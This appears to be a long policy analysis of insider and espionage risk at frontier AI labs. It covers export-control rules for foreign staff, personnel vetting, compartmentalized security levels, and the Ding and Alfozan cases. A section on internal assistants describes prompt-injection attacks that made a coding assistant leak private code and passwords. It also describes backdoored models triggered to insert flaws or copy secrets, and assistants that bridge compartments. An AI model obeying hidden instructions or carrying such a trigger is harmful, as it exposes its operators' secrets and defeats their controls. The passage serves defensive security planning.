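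Most university science is exempt from these rules because it is fundamental research, meaning research intended for free publication. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore work on a new training method that the group plans to publish. The exemption no longer applies if a sponsor gains the right to block publication. It also does not cover controlled material that someone brings into the project, such as a chip maker's confidential design manual, even if everything the students write about it will be public.

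A collaborative lab can avoid much licensing work by deciding at the start which projects it will publish, but publishing may also expose valuable methods. Ison told the House committee that the old approach, in which the government classified what was dangerous and left the rest of basic research open, no longer fully fits present conditions because unclassified work can still carry high risk. Export law also gives a company little help in protecting a training method that is not on any export control list, even if that method is its most valuable secret.

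### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied equally to a British safety researcher with a work visa and a stranger in Beijing.

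Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and also cut off its foreign staff. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began to restore access. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counts the shutdown as lasting nineteen days.

Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by the technology news site The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month. The letter had much the same effect as a ban at one company for two and a half weeks. The agreement covered only those two models, so the government could impose such a restriction again on any lab.

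The letter applied to every foreign person, so vetting could not have helped anyone at Anthropic unless it led to a licence. A lab can still prepare for such an order by recording which staff count as foreign persons and what each of them can access, and by making sure that more than one person knows how to do each task essential to running a model safely. Otherwise, a sudden order could leave a safety test half finished, with nobody allowed to complete it.

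### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

Khawam and Schnabel published their alternative in July, a few weeks after the episode. They want AI labs to adapt the technology control plan, a document that defence contractors and chip makers have long used to set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Under the Commerce Department's guidance, such a plan should include management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training, and regular self-evaluation.

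The lab would first sort jobs by how much harm someone could do with the access, then match the checks to the job.

| Access | Checks |
|---|---|
| Most jobs, with no need for controlled information | Immigration status and lists of restricted parties |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for dangerous weapons or cyber abilities | A review of the person's contacts with certain countries |
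| Moving raw model weights or switching off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from government security clearances, and continuing checks |

The review of contacts comes from arms export rules. Under these rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from access. They direct employers to look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business ties, and other signs that the person might pass things on. For the most sensitive jobs, the lab would also consider foreign influence, foreign preference and money troubles, as the government does when deciding on a clearance.

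The lab would also log what staff type into internal models and what the models output. An ordinary access log records who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Records of prompts and outputs would deter misuse and help the lab report any violation.

When a job involves controlled technology, the lab would apply for a licence and keep the person away from that work while the application is pending. Labs would still exclude some Chinese nationals, because American arms export policy is to refuse licences for them and a lab cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under arms export rules. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect labs to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, but to let them use models for other purposes.

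This kind of vetting can also conflict with privacy law. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written consent, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules for a few defined jobs.

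The proposal is sensible in most respects, but a secret recommendation would leave the employee no chance to correct a mistaken match.

 

People who lose a government clearance can usually learn the reasons and appeal, and staff at AI labs would need something similar.

Reviewing a person's foreign contacts can come close to excluding people by nationality. A Chinese researcher who phones family in China every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, so a strict reviewer could flag almost everyone from China. The reviewer has to ask what the contact involves and whether anyone could use it as leverage over the researcher.

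### Government help with vetting

A week before the Commerce Department's letter, the same administration offered to help AI companies vet their staff. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres.

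The offer is voluntary, and a partnership could go ahead without any vetting. The memorandum does not specify which employees the government would check, what standard it would use, or what would happen to someone it advised against. Still, the government can search intelligence files that no company can see, and those are the most likely place to find ties an applicant has hidden.

The US government normally grants security clearances only to American citizens, so a lab that required one for its most sensitive work would exclude foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. Proposals for clearance-like checks therefore need to distinguish them from actual clearances. RAND's strictest level for protecting insights accepts either a clearance or an equivalent, and Khawam and Schnabel would use the clearance criteria without the citizenship requirement.

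Some campaigners want more scrutiny of foreign staff at AI companies. According to Mint, Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that a spy could learn a lot without stealing a model, just by finding out what a company is working on and with whom. That is true of anyone in the building, including Americans.

In August, the White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which accepts that security measures must not unduly slow innovation. According to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, it proposes automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of funded projects, and more counterintelligence support for research centres outside government. It also promises to attract and keep "top-tier global talent", whereas the 2025 National Security Strategy warned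 that foreign talent undercuts American workers.

Immigration policy runs counter to the promise. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, reports the promise alongside a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas and a four-year limit on student visas. A court had overturned the fee, but the administration was preparing to propose it again. Under the four-year limit, a student on a six-year doctorate would have to apply for an extension to finish.

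### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides disagree partly about how well nationality predicts risk, but even a strong link would not settle whether to exclude people by nationality. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 staff, 100 come from listed countries. Each of the 100 has a 1 per cent chance of passing on secrets, and everyone else has a 0.1 per cent chance. The lab should expect one leaker among the 100 and 0.9 among the other 900. Excluding the 100 would remove just over half the expected leaks, but the lab would also lose about 99 people who would not have passed on secrets. If the 100 were only twice as likely as the others to pass on secrets, excluding them would remove about 18 per cent of the expected leaks, and the lab would still lose 100 staff.

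These rates are invented, and the senators' letters don't include the data needed to calculate real ones. The benefit would also shrink over time, because a foreign intelligence service that can no longer use its own citizens will try harder to recruit other people.

The senators are largely right that vetting before entry cannot detect coercion. Vetting can show that someone has close family within a hostile government's reach, but not whether officials will threaten that family next year or whether the researcher would give in. It also doesn't reliably catch people who have already changed sides. Ames passed two lie-detector tests while spying. But exclusion by passport also handles coercion badly, since a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai faces the same threat as a visitor. Limiting what each person can access reduces the damage in both cases.

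The harm from losing talent depends on the kind of laboratory. At a weapons laboratory, one leak could be disastrous and much of the work is closed to foreigners anyway, so exclusion does relatively little harm. Ison, whose department enforces exclusion at weapons laboratories, warned the House committee that blanket prohibitions elsewhere could harm American science. He also called training more Americans the best long-term strategy, but a student who starts a degree now will not lead a research team for many years.

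*America is still beating China in the AI race*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, warns that driving out Chinese researchers could squander the American lead, because those who leave may go to work for the competitor the policy was meant to hold back. That argument is stronger for a researcher who would have stayed for twenty years than for a visitor who was always going home after six months. A lab could reasonably be stricter with short-term visitors, especially those paid by an institute abroad, without considering their nationality.

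## Limiting what each person inside can see

Even a lab that vets people carefully should assume that one of them will eventually leak something, but it can limit how much that person knows. The usual method is to divide the lab's secrets into compartments, each open only to a named list of people who need the information.

Compartments matter more for know-how than for weights, because every researcher needs some of the know-how to work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their security levels for algorithmic insights around compartments.

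### Two hundred researchers and ten projects

Suppose 200 researchers work on ten projects, and each researcher has the same 0.1 per cent yearly chance of leaking as in the earlier example. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. If everyone can read everything, a single leak can expose all ten projects.

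Now the lab splits into ten compartments of 20 people. The chance of at least one leak stays at 18 per cent, because 200 people still work there. But each leak exposes one project instead of ten, so the yearly risk to each project falls to about 2 per cent.

Few labs could separate people this neatly, because directors and system administrators usually need access to multiple projects. The table therefore also shows a lab where ten of the 200 people can read everything.

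| Arrangement | At least one leak in a year | Yearly risk to each project | One person exposes all ten projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can read everything | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Ten compartments of 20 | 18% | 2% | Cannot happen |
| Ten compartments of 19, plus ten people with full access | 18% | 2.9% | 1% |

In the last arrangement, the ten people with full access are 5 per cent of the staff but account for about a third of the expected damage, measured by the number of projects exposed. A lab that can do only ten thorough background checks should probably start with them.

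Compartments help even more when secrets are useful only together. If a rival needs the methods of two particular projects, the chance that both leak in the same year falls from 18 per cent in the open lab to about 0.04 per cent with ten separate compartments.

These figures again assume that leaks happen at random, but a spy targeting one project could use its membership list to choose whom to approach. Risk also accumulates, so a yearly risk of 2 per cent becomes almost 10 per cent over five years.

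Each lab has to decide where the boundaries go. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest separating, for example, new model designs from methods of processing training data, or research prototypes from finished products. They would put tighter limits on techniques that apply widely or stay valuable for years. Smaller compartments reduce what each leak exposes but create more boundaries for people to work across. Going from 10 compartments to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

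### Need-to-know at ISL2 and ISL3

RAND follows one hypothetical request through all five levels. Dr Chen's team is deciding which training data to prioritise, so she needs to know how well a training recipe found by another team works with different mixes of data. The recipe reaches a given level of ability with much less computing power than competitors use.

In a lab with no limits, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. ISL1 adds ordinary security such as encryption and two-step login, but any employee can still open the other team's files. An attacker who steals any employee's login can therefore read the recipe.

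At ISL2, the recipe team doesn't share its files with other teams. Chen asks her manager for the information she needs, and her manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends back a summary of how the results vary with the data. Chen never sees the recipe and doesn't need to. Someone who breaks into her account gets only her own team's work and the summary.

ISL2 should stop most opportunistic professional hackers. It depends on managers' judgement, though, so it does little against an employee whose friend on the recipe team will explain everything. It burdens research only slightly, mainly through the time people spend asking and summarising. If each of the 200 researchers made one request a month, and each summary took two hours to write, the lab would spend 4,800 hours a year on summaries, or nearly three full-time jobs.

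Under ISL3, the habit becomes a formal system. Each compartment gets a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and its members sign a confidentiality agreement that names the codeword. In RAND's example, the recipe belongs to ALPINE and Chen's team to SUMMIT. The login system checks the membership list, so a manager can't quietly make an exception. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. The system raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

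At this level the lab also introduces the insider programme described earlier, whose software flags unusual activity. Labels on sensitive files stop people from saving them to unapproved places, and other controls limit screenshots, printing and copying text into unapproved programs. Administrators get special access for a particular task and a limited time. Security staff check desks and devices at random, because software cannot detect a printout left beside a keyboard.

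ISL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. An employee who tries to gather material from several compartments leaves a pattern of requests that can expose them. Someone who only wants the secrets of their own compartment is much less likely to be caught, since reading those files is their job.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to begin interfering noticeably with work at ISL3. Researchers can't use their own laptops or USB drives, and someone with an idea that spans two projects has to wait for permission. Monitoring also takes up investigators' time. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 200 researchers each week, it would produce 104 false alarms a year, while the leak rate assumed above implies one real leaker every five years. A researcher who is curious about everything would probably trigger many of the false alarms.

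### Separate keys and separate buildings

ISL4 is meant to stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups, including those that have planted an employee. Each compartment now has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE members must approve Chen's request. If she copies part of the summary into a new document, the operating system marks that document as sensitive too and stops her from sending it anywhere unauthorised.

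Each copy of a critical document also carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient. If the document turns up at a competitor, the lab can trace it to a person and a date. The mark doesn't help if the recipient memorises the content and explains it in their own words. Another ISL4 measure, the "canary trap", may still work in that case. The lab gives different people slightly different versions of a recipe, perhaps with one setting changed, and if an altered setting appears elsewhere, it identifies the leaker. But the lab has to keep track of which recipes are false, or someone may waste a training run on one.

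People in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties, so that a substitute may notice anything strange. The lab removes Wi-Fi from secure buildings, searches people on the way out and bans coding assistants that send data to outside companies. It also monitors employees' travel and relationships. RAND expects these restrictions to change how the whole organisation works, and advises labs that may need ISL4 to start early on slow work such as shielding rooms against radio signals.

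ISL5 adds physical separation. The most sensitive compartments work in isolated buildings with no network connection to the outside, and nobody belongs to two of them at once. Someone who moves from one to another may have to wait through a cooling-off period. Compartments also buy equipment from different suppliers, so one compromised supplier cannot expose them all. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to an administrative office, two ALPINE researchers prepare the answer and a security officer reviews it. Two people then hand it over on a controlled storage device, which the lab wipes afterwards.

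ISL5 is meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If ten projects are in separate compartments, an attacker who wants all of them needs ten separate operations, but an employee the attacker recruits can still leak what is in their own compartment.

These restrictions severely hinder research. Nobody is allowed to work on the secrets from home, and some staff may have to live on site. The rules apply even when a system has failed and the person who could fix it is in the wrong compartment. If each of Chen's requests took ten hours of staff time, 200 requests a month in a lab of 200 researchers would take up the equivalent of about 14 full-time jobs.

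Compartments may do more harm when researchers don't know what to ask for. Chen at least knows the recipe exists, but a researcher who doesn't know that another compartment has solved the same problem will spend months solving it again. AI research often advances when someone combines a data method with a design method, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ban on working in two compartments as particularly hard for the field.

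### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's experts largely agreed on ISL1, ISL2 and the need for compartments. They disagreed strongly over measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or the lab's culture.

Experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would cost a lot, and those who stressed the cost generally accepted that a determined state would get past anything weaker. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost to a particular organisation. More data on attacks would not settle that, because the answer depends on how valuable the secret is and how long it will stay secret. For example, it makes little sense to move 20 people into an isolated building to protect a method that rivals will find within six months, because the building would take longer than that to finish.

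Using different levels for different projects makes sense for most labs. A lab could run most of its work at ISL2 or ISL3 and keep one or two projects at ISL4. A visiting academic who helps build a public test would then hardly notice the restrictions.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government). According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets covered hardware and software for training and running large AI models, including the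 design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres, and the US Department of Justice says the job gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software. Opening files with that information therefore looked like a normal part of his job.

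In 2024, prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. Google had software to catch confidential data leaving its network, but it missed these uploads. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, McConnell (2026), a lawyer at BakerHostetler, concludes from the case that companies should monitor how people use their access as well as restrict it.

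Google noticed nothing until December 2023, more than 18 months after the first alleged upload, when an investigator asked Ding why he had sent more files to a second personal account. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He was in China that day, and according to the indictment, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States to make it look as if he was there.

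Ding resigned on 26 December. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that Google then learned he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. Google locked his laptop, and its security staff found surveillance footage of the colleague with the badge. When the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, he had a flight to Beijing booked for the next day.

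Some of the warning signs were outside Google's network. Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company by about June 2022, and allegedly spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China. A manager who asked about outside work might have learned something, or at least received a false answer that Google could check.

The technical controls in ISL3 might also have helped. They limit copying from sensitive files into unapproved programs and stop people from saving labelled files to personal cloud storage. Compartments would probably have reduced the theft without preventing it. Ding needed to know about the data centre software, but he may not have needed the details of the chips and the network card.

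Lawyers at the trial disputed how widely Google had shared these documents. The 2024 indictment described access as limited to a subset of employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. The defence had a motive to argue this, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The jury still convicted, but at the leak rate assumed earlier, 160,000 people with access would produce about 160 leaks a year.

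On 20 August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside Ding's seven espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the finding that there was "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The trade secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge found the standard range of zero to six months too low.

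Each trade secret count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. If someone can copy what Bloomberg Government describes as more than ten years of Google's design work and serve less than one year, a lab should not rely on the courts to deter theft.

### OpenAI's shared code

OpenAI faced similar questions about access in late 2026. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried, that it kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack.

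OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, nor does it contain the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the five people agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts may cover different periods or rest on different definitions of "sensitive". Even without the "critical details", the shared repository could still contain many useful ones.

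A shared repository lets an engineer reuse a colleague's code, see why something broke, and fix it without asking anyone. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

But when employees have broad access, so does anyone who takes over one of their accounts. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. In August, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Building that security in from the start would have taken less work.

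### Assistants that can read everything

The size of OpenAI's repository used to offer some protection, because it was so dense and complicated that a thief might not find anything useful. AI agents, including the assistants that labs give their own staff, can now search that much material quickly.

An internal assistant that can read the whole code base may show people restricted files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such an assistant as an intermediary with "broader permissions than any individual user". If the lab trained it on the code, it may also reproduce a restricted method from memory while completing a program for someone who isn't cleared to see that method.

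In the lab with ten compartments, one such assistant could let all 200 researchers reach all ten projects again by asking the right questions. The yearly risk to each project could then return to 18 per cent.

The remedy depends on where the assistant gets its information. If it looks up files, the lab can limit its searches to files the person asking is allowed to see. If it learned the information in training, checking permissions does not help, because there is no file to block. The lab then has to keep sensitive code out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment. ISL2 already includes control over which insights go into training data. The ISL4 ban on outside coding assistants addresses a different problem, since an assistant running on the lab's own servers can still reveal one compartment's information to people in another.

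Attackers can also manipulate an assistant. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, leak source code and passwords from private repositories. A more elaborate attack would poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, then copies secrets to a less protected place. Anthropic has shown that part of this is possible by building models that put security flaws into their code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. RAND reports that security staff at leading companies worry about insights being stolen this way, but it gives no case of it happening.

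Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer arrested in October, who has pleaded not guilty, used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If the allegation is true, the engineer used the tool to do in minutes what might have taken days of suspicious browsing. A lab therefore needs to log the questions people ask its AI assistants as well as the files they open.

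Narrower permissions make assistants less useful, especially for finding connections between projects. A lab could let an assistant report that another compartment has relevant work without describing it, and have a person approve the next step. This would still reveal that the work exists, but it would spare Chen's colleagues some duplicated effort.

### How a joint lab might be divided

A joint international lab would have to compartmentalise information between governments as well as between teams. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a European institution with two security tiers. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

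Lower-tier programmes would mostly work through networks of universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes would handle work that could be misused, such as AI for cyber security, which can also help attackers. They would almost always use in-house teams, often in secure facilities, with very limited outside collaboration. Partners' access would depend on how much the institution trusts them and what security clearance they hold.

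The arrangement also solves a political problem. Every member country wants some of the research and money at home, but a single site is easier to secure. Under this plan, the open work can spread across the continent while the sensitive work stays in one place.

Two tiers are a coarse division, though, and the upper tier would need compartments of its own. If 100 of the 200 researchers work in the upper tier and can all read each other's work, the yearly chance of a leak from that tier is about 10 per cent, and the leak could expose everything the institution most wants to protect.

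Petropoulos and colleagues also want "systems engineers" who keep a broad view of the institution's work and connect its programmes with each other and with industry. This would help research but make security harder, because the engineers would know something about every programme and regularly talk to outsiders. It also conflicts with ISL5, which forbids anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments. The institution could limit the engineers to the lower tier, but then they could not connect the more sensitive teams, which most need to hear about each other's work.

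Timing is another difficulty, because the leadership would assign a programme to a tier after a three-month trial and the programme would then run for five to seven years. A harmless project can become sensitive in its third year, and by then a dozen university partners may know the method.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more closed design in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would be exclusive and highly secure, with no counterpart to the open lower tier for its advanced work. A spy would have fewer ways in, but everything worth stealing would be in one organisation, and no comparable lab outside could check its claims.

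Both designs have to account for outside safety researchers, who may need the same access that makes copying possible. A researcher testing whether a model gives dangerous answers can work through a chat window without access to the weights, but studying what happens inside the model while it runs requires loading the weights on a machine. The lab can provide that machine on its own premises and let only the results leave. This protects the weights file but does not stop the researcher from learning how the model works.

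Access is hardest to limit for a reviewer who has to judge whether the lab as a whole is doing something dangerous. Compartments make this judgement difficult even for employees, since a person who sees one harmless piece may not realise that the combined work is dangerous. RAND includes protected channels for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but whistleblowers can report only what they have seen, so someone independent needs access to work across compartments.

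Under the assumed numbers, the added risk of giving three outside reviewers access to all ten compartments is acceptable. If each reviewer had the same 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, the yearly risk to each project would rise from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent. There would also be a 0.3 per cent chance that a reviewer would leak everything at once. A lab that already gives ten of its own managers and administrators full access would struggle to argue that three carefully vetted reviewers are too many.

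## Recruitment, pressure and careless talk while people are in post

The calculations about compartments gave every researcher the same small chance of leaking each year, but a real person's chance changes. Someone who was honest at the interview may, three years later, be deep in debt, furious with a manager, or worried about a brother whom officials back home have started to visit. In a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk software start-up Above Security, says the traditional approach verifies who someone is and then trusts what they do, which can miss a threat that develops over time. Nahum has a product to sell, but the criticism applies to any check that a lab makes only once.

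### How recruiters approach people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion, seduction and elicitation among the ways to get secrets through people. Ideology and grievance, which they don't list separately, are reasons a person might agree, and a recruiter can use them with any of these approaches.

An offer of money may look harmless at first. Suppose a consultancy pays a researcher $500 for an hour's conversation about trends in AI chips. The next calls are also general, but in the fifth the client asks how the lab filters its training data. By then the researcher has taken $2,000 without telling anyone at work, and can't easily report the client without admitting it. Some payments are much larger. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass on private information about users linked to critics of Saudi Arabia.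 He was convicted in 2022 of spying for the kingdom and sentenced to 42 months in prison.

People who leak for ideological reasons may think they are doing the right thing. They may feel loyal to the country they grew up in, or believe that no single company should control advanced AI. A recruiter would then describe the leak as a service to that cause. Stated opinions are a poor guide to who will leak, because many academics openly say research should be public and a spy has good reason to keep quiet.

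A recruiter can exploit a grievance that the lab may have caused. A researcher left off an important paper will probably enjoy talking to someone who thinks the omission was outrageous. The recruiter may not need to offer anything except sympathy and, later, a job where people would appreciate the work. A lab can do more about grievance than about the other motives, by dealing with the complaint.

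Threats can target the researcher or, as in the senators' argument about China, relatives abroad. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the Journal that intruders may be looking for technical secrets and also for personal ones that they can use for blackmail. A personal secret might be an affair, a gambling debt or an earlier leak that seemed trivial at the time.

Seduction can be quick or slow. OpenAI tells its staff that a foreign spy service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, the service sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. In a slower version, someone begins an ordinary relationship and asks nothing about work for months.

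Elicitation doesn't require a secret relationship. The person asking may flatter the researcher, share something confidential, or say something wrong and wait for a correction. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might remark that a certain model must have needed 50,000 chips, and an engineer who worked on it might reply "Less than half that" without realising they had disclosed anything.

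Someone can work out a secret from several small answers, even if no single answer reveals it. Suppose an important setting in a training recipe could be any whole number from 1 to 64. Learning whether it is higher or lower than a given guess can halve the range each time, so six answers are enough to find it. Those answers could come from six colleagues at six different parties.

| Approach | Possible signs | Innocent explanations |
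|---|---|---|
| Payment | Spending that the salary doesn't explain; vagueness about a side job | Sold shares, an inheritance, a dull side job |
| Ideology | Collecting material from projects the person has no part in | Curiosity, or a planned change of team |
| Grievance | Repeated complaints; keeping copies of work as "evidence" | The complaint is justified |
| Threats | Sudden distress, unplanned trips home, new requests for access | A sick parent, a new project |
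| Seduction | A new partner who asks detailed questions about work and avoids colleagues | A shy partner who takes an interest |
| Elicitation | A new acquaintance who keeps returning to one technical detail | A researcher with the same problem |

These signs are too common to justify an accusation. In a lab of 500 people, perhaps 100 will show at least one of them in a given year. If one of those 100 is being recruited, a security team that interrogated them all would needlessly upset the other 99 and might give a few of them a grievance. A manager who privately asks someone whether they are all right risks much less, and the question is worth asking whatever the cause of the signs.

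### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. The two sides in his case interpret the same signs very differently.

On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the device was concealed with toilet paper, its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI determined it had been there since about 28 September. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) identifies it as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and storage card, made by a company in China. Meetings in the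 room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

The complaint says security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorised to use it. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) includes a still from the footage. The caption says it shows him planting a hidden device on 5 October, which would be after staff found the first one.

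Prosecutors also rely on questions Alfozan allegedly typed. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), he used an internal tool to ask about building addresses, the capacities and calendars of meeting rooms, and where executives worked and met outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen to it live and encrypt its memory card.

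Other searches concerned Saudi Arabia. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, describes repeated searches about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Alfozan allegedly looked up a visit by ministry officials on 9 September and then tried to find what colleagues had written about it on Slack. Investigators also reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

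Over the same period, a member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors have not named, tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in the kingdom. The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes a WhatsApp message in which the royal told him that Saudi Arabia "needs you more then the US". Alfozan answered "100", a common way of agreeing. Prosecutors say he was also in contact with the Saudi communications minister, who took part in a round table that Alfozan hosted in September.

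The government has charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The indictment of 27 October does not include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Nobody has charged him with acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. OpenAI says it has no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

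Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Prosecutors pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence told the court that he was about to start parental leave, that his wife had to leave the country by that date under immigration rules, and that he was close to becoming a US citizen. They said the electronics at his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, also objected that Alfozan's birthplace had attracted more attention than anything else in the case, and said that a person's birthplace is not evidence of anything.

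About a week before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. But on 23 November they filed a longer account, described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They wrote that investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings from September, "meticulously categorised" with names and dates. He appeared to have uploaded some of the files to Dropbox, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors wrote that many of the recorded discussions involved what may be trade secrets.

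The judge, Alex Tse, released him the next day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Tse said the case so far involved "no spy story". On 25 November the government asked for Alfozan to go back into custody, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. A hearing was due on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

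OpenAI appears to have found the recorder late. A device installed on 28 September and removed by staff on 30 September could have recorded for at most 72 hours. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings, and the filing gives dates throughout September for OpenAI meetings. If all of this is right, most of the recording happened before 28 September or on another device.

Antena 3 reported that a routine check of the room turned up the device. No published account attributes the discovery to a colleague's suspicion or an alarm from monitoring software. Regular searches of meeting rooms cost little and don't intrude on anyone's private life. A weekly search would limit any hidden recorder to about a week of meetings.

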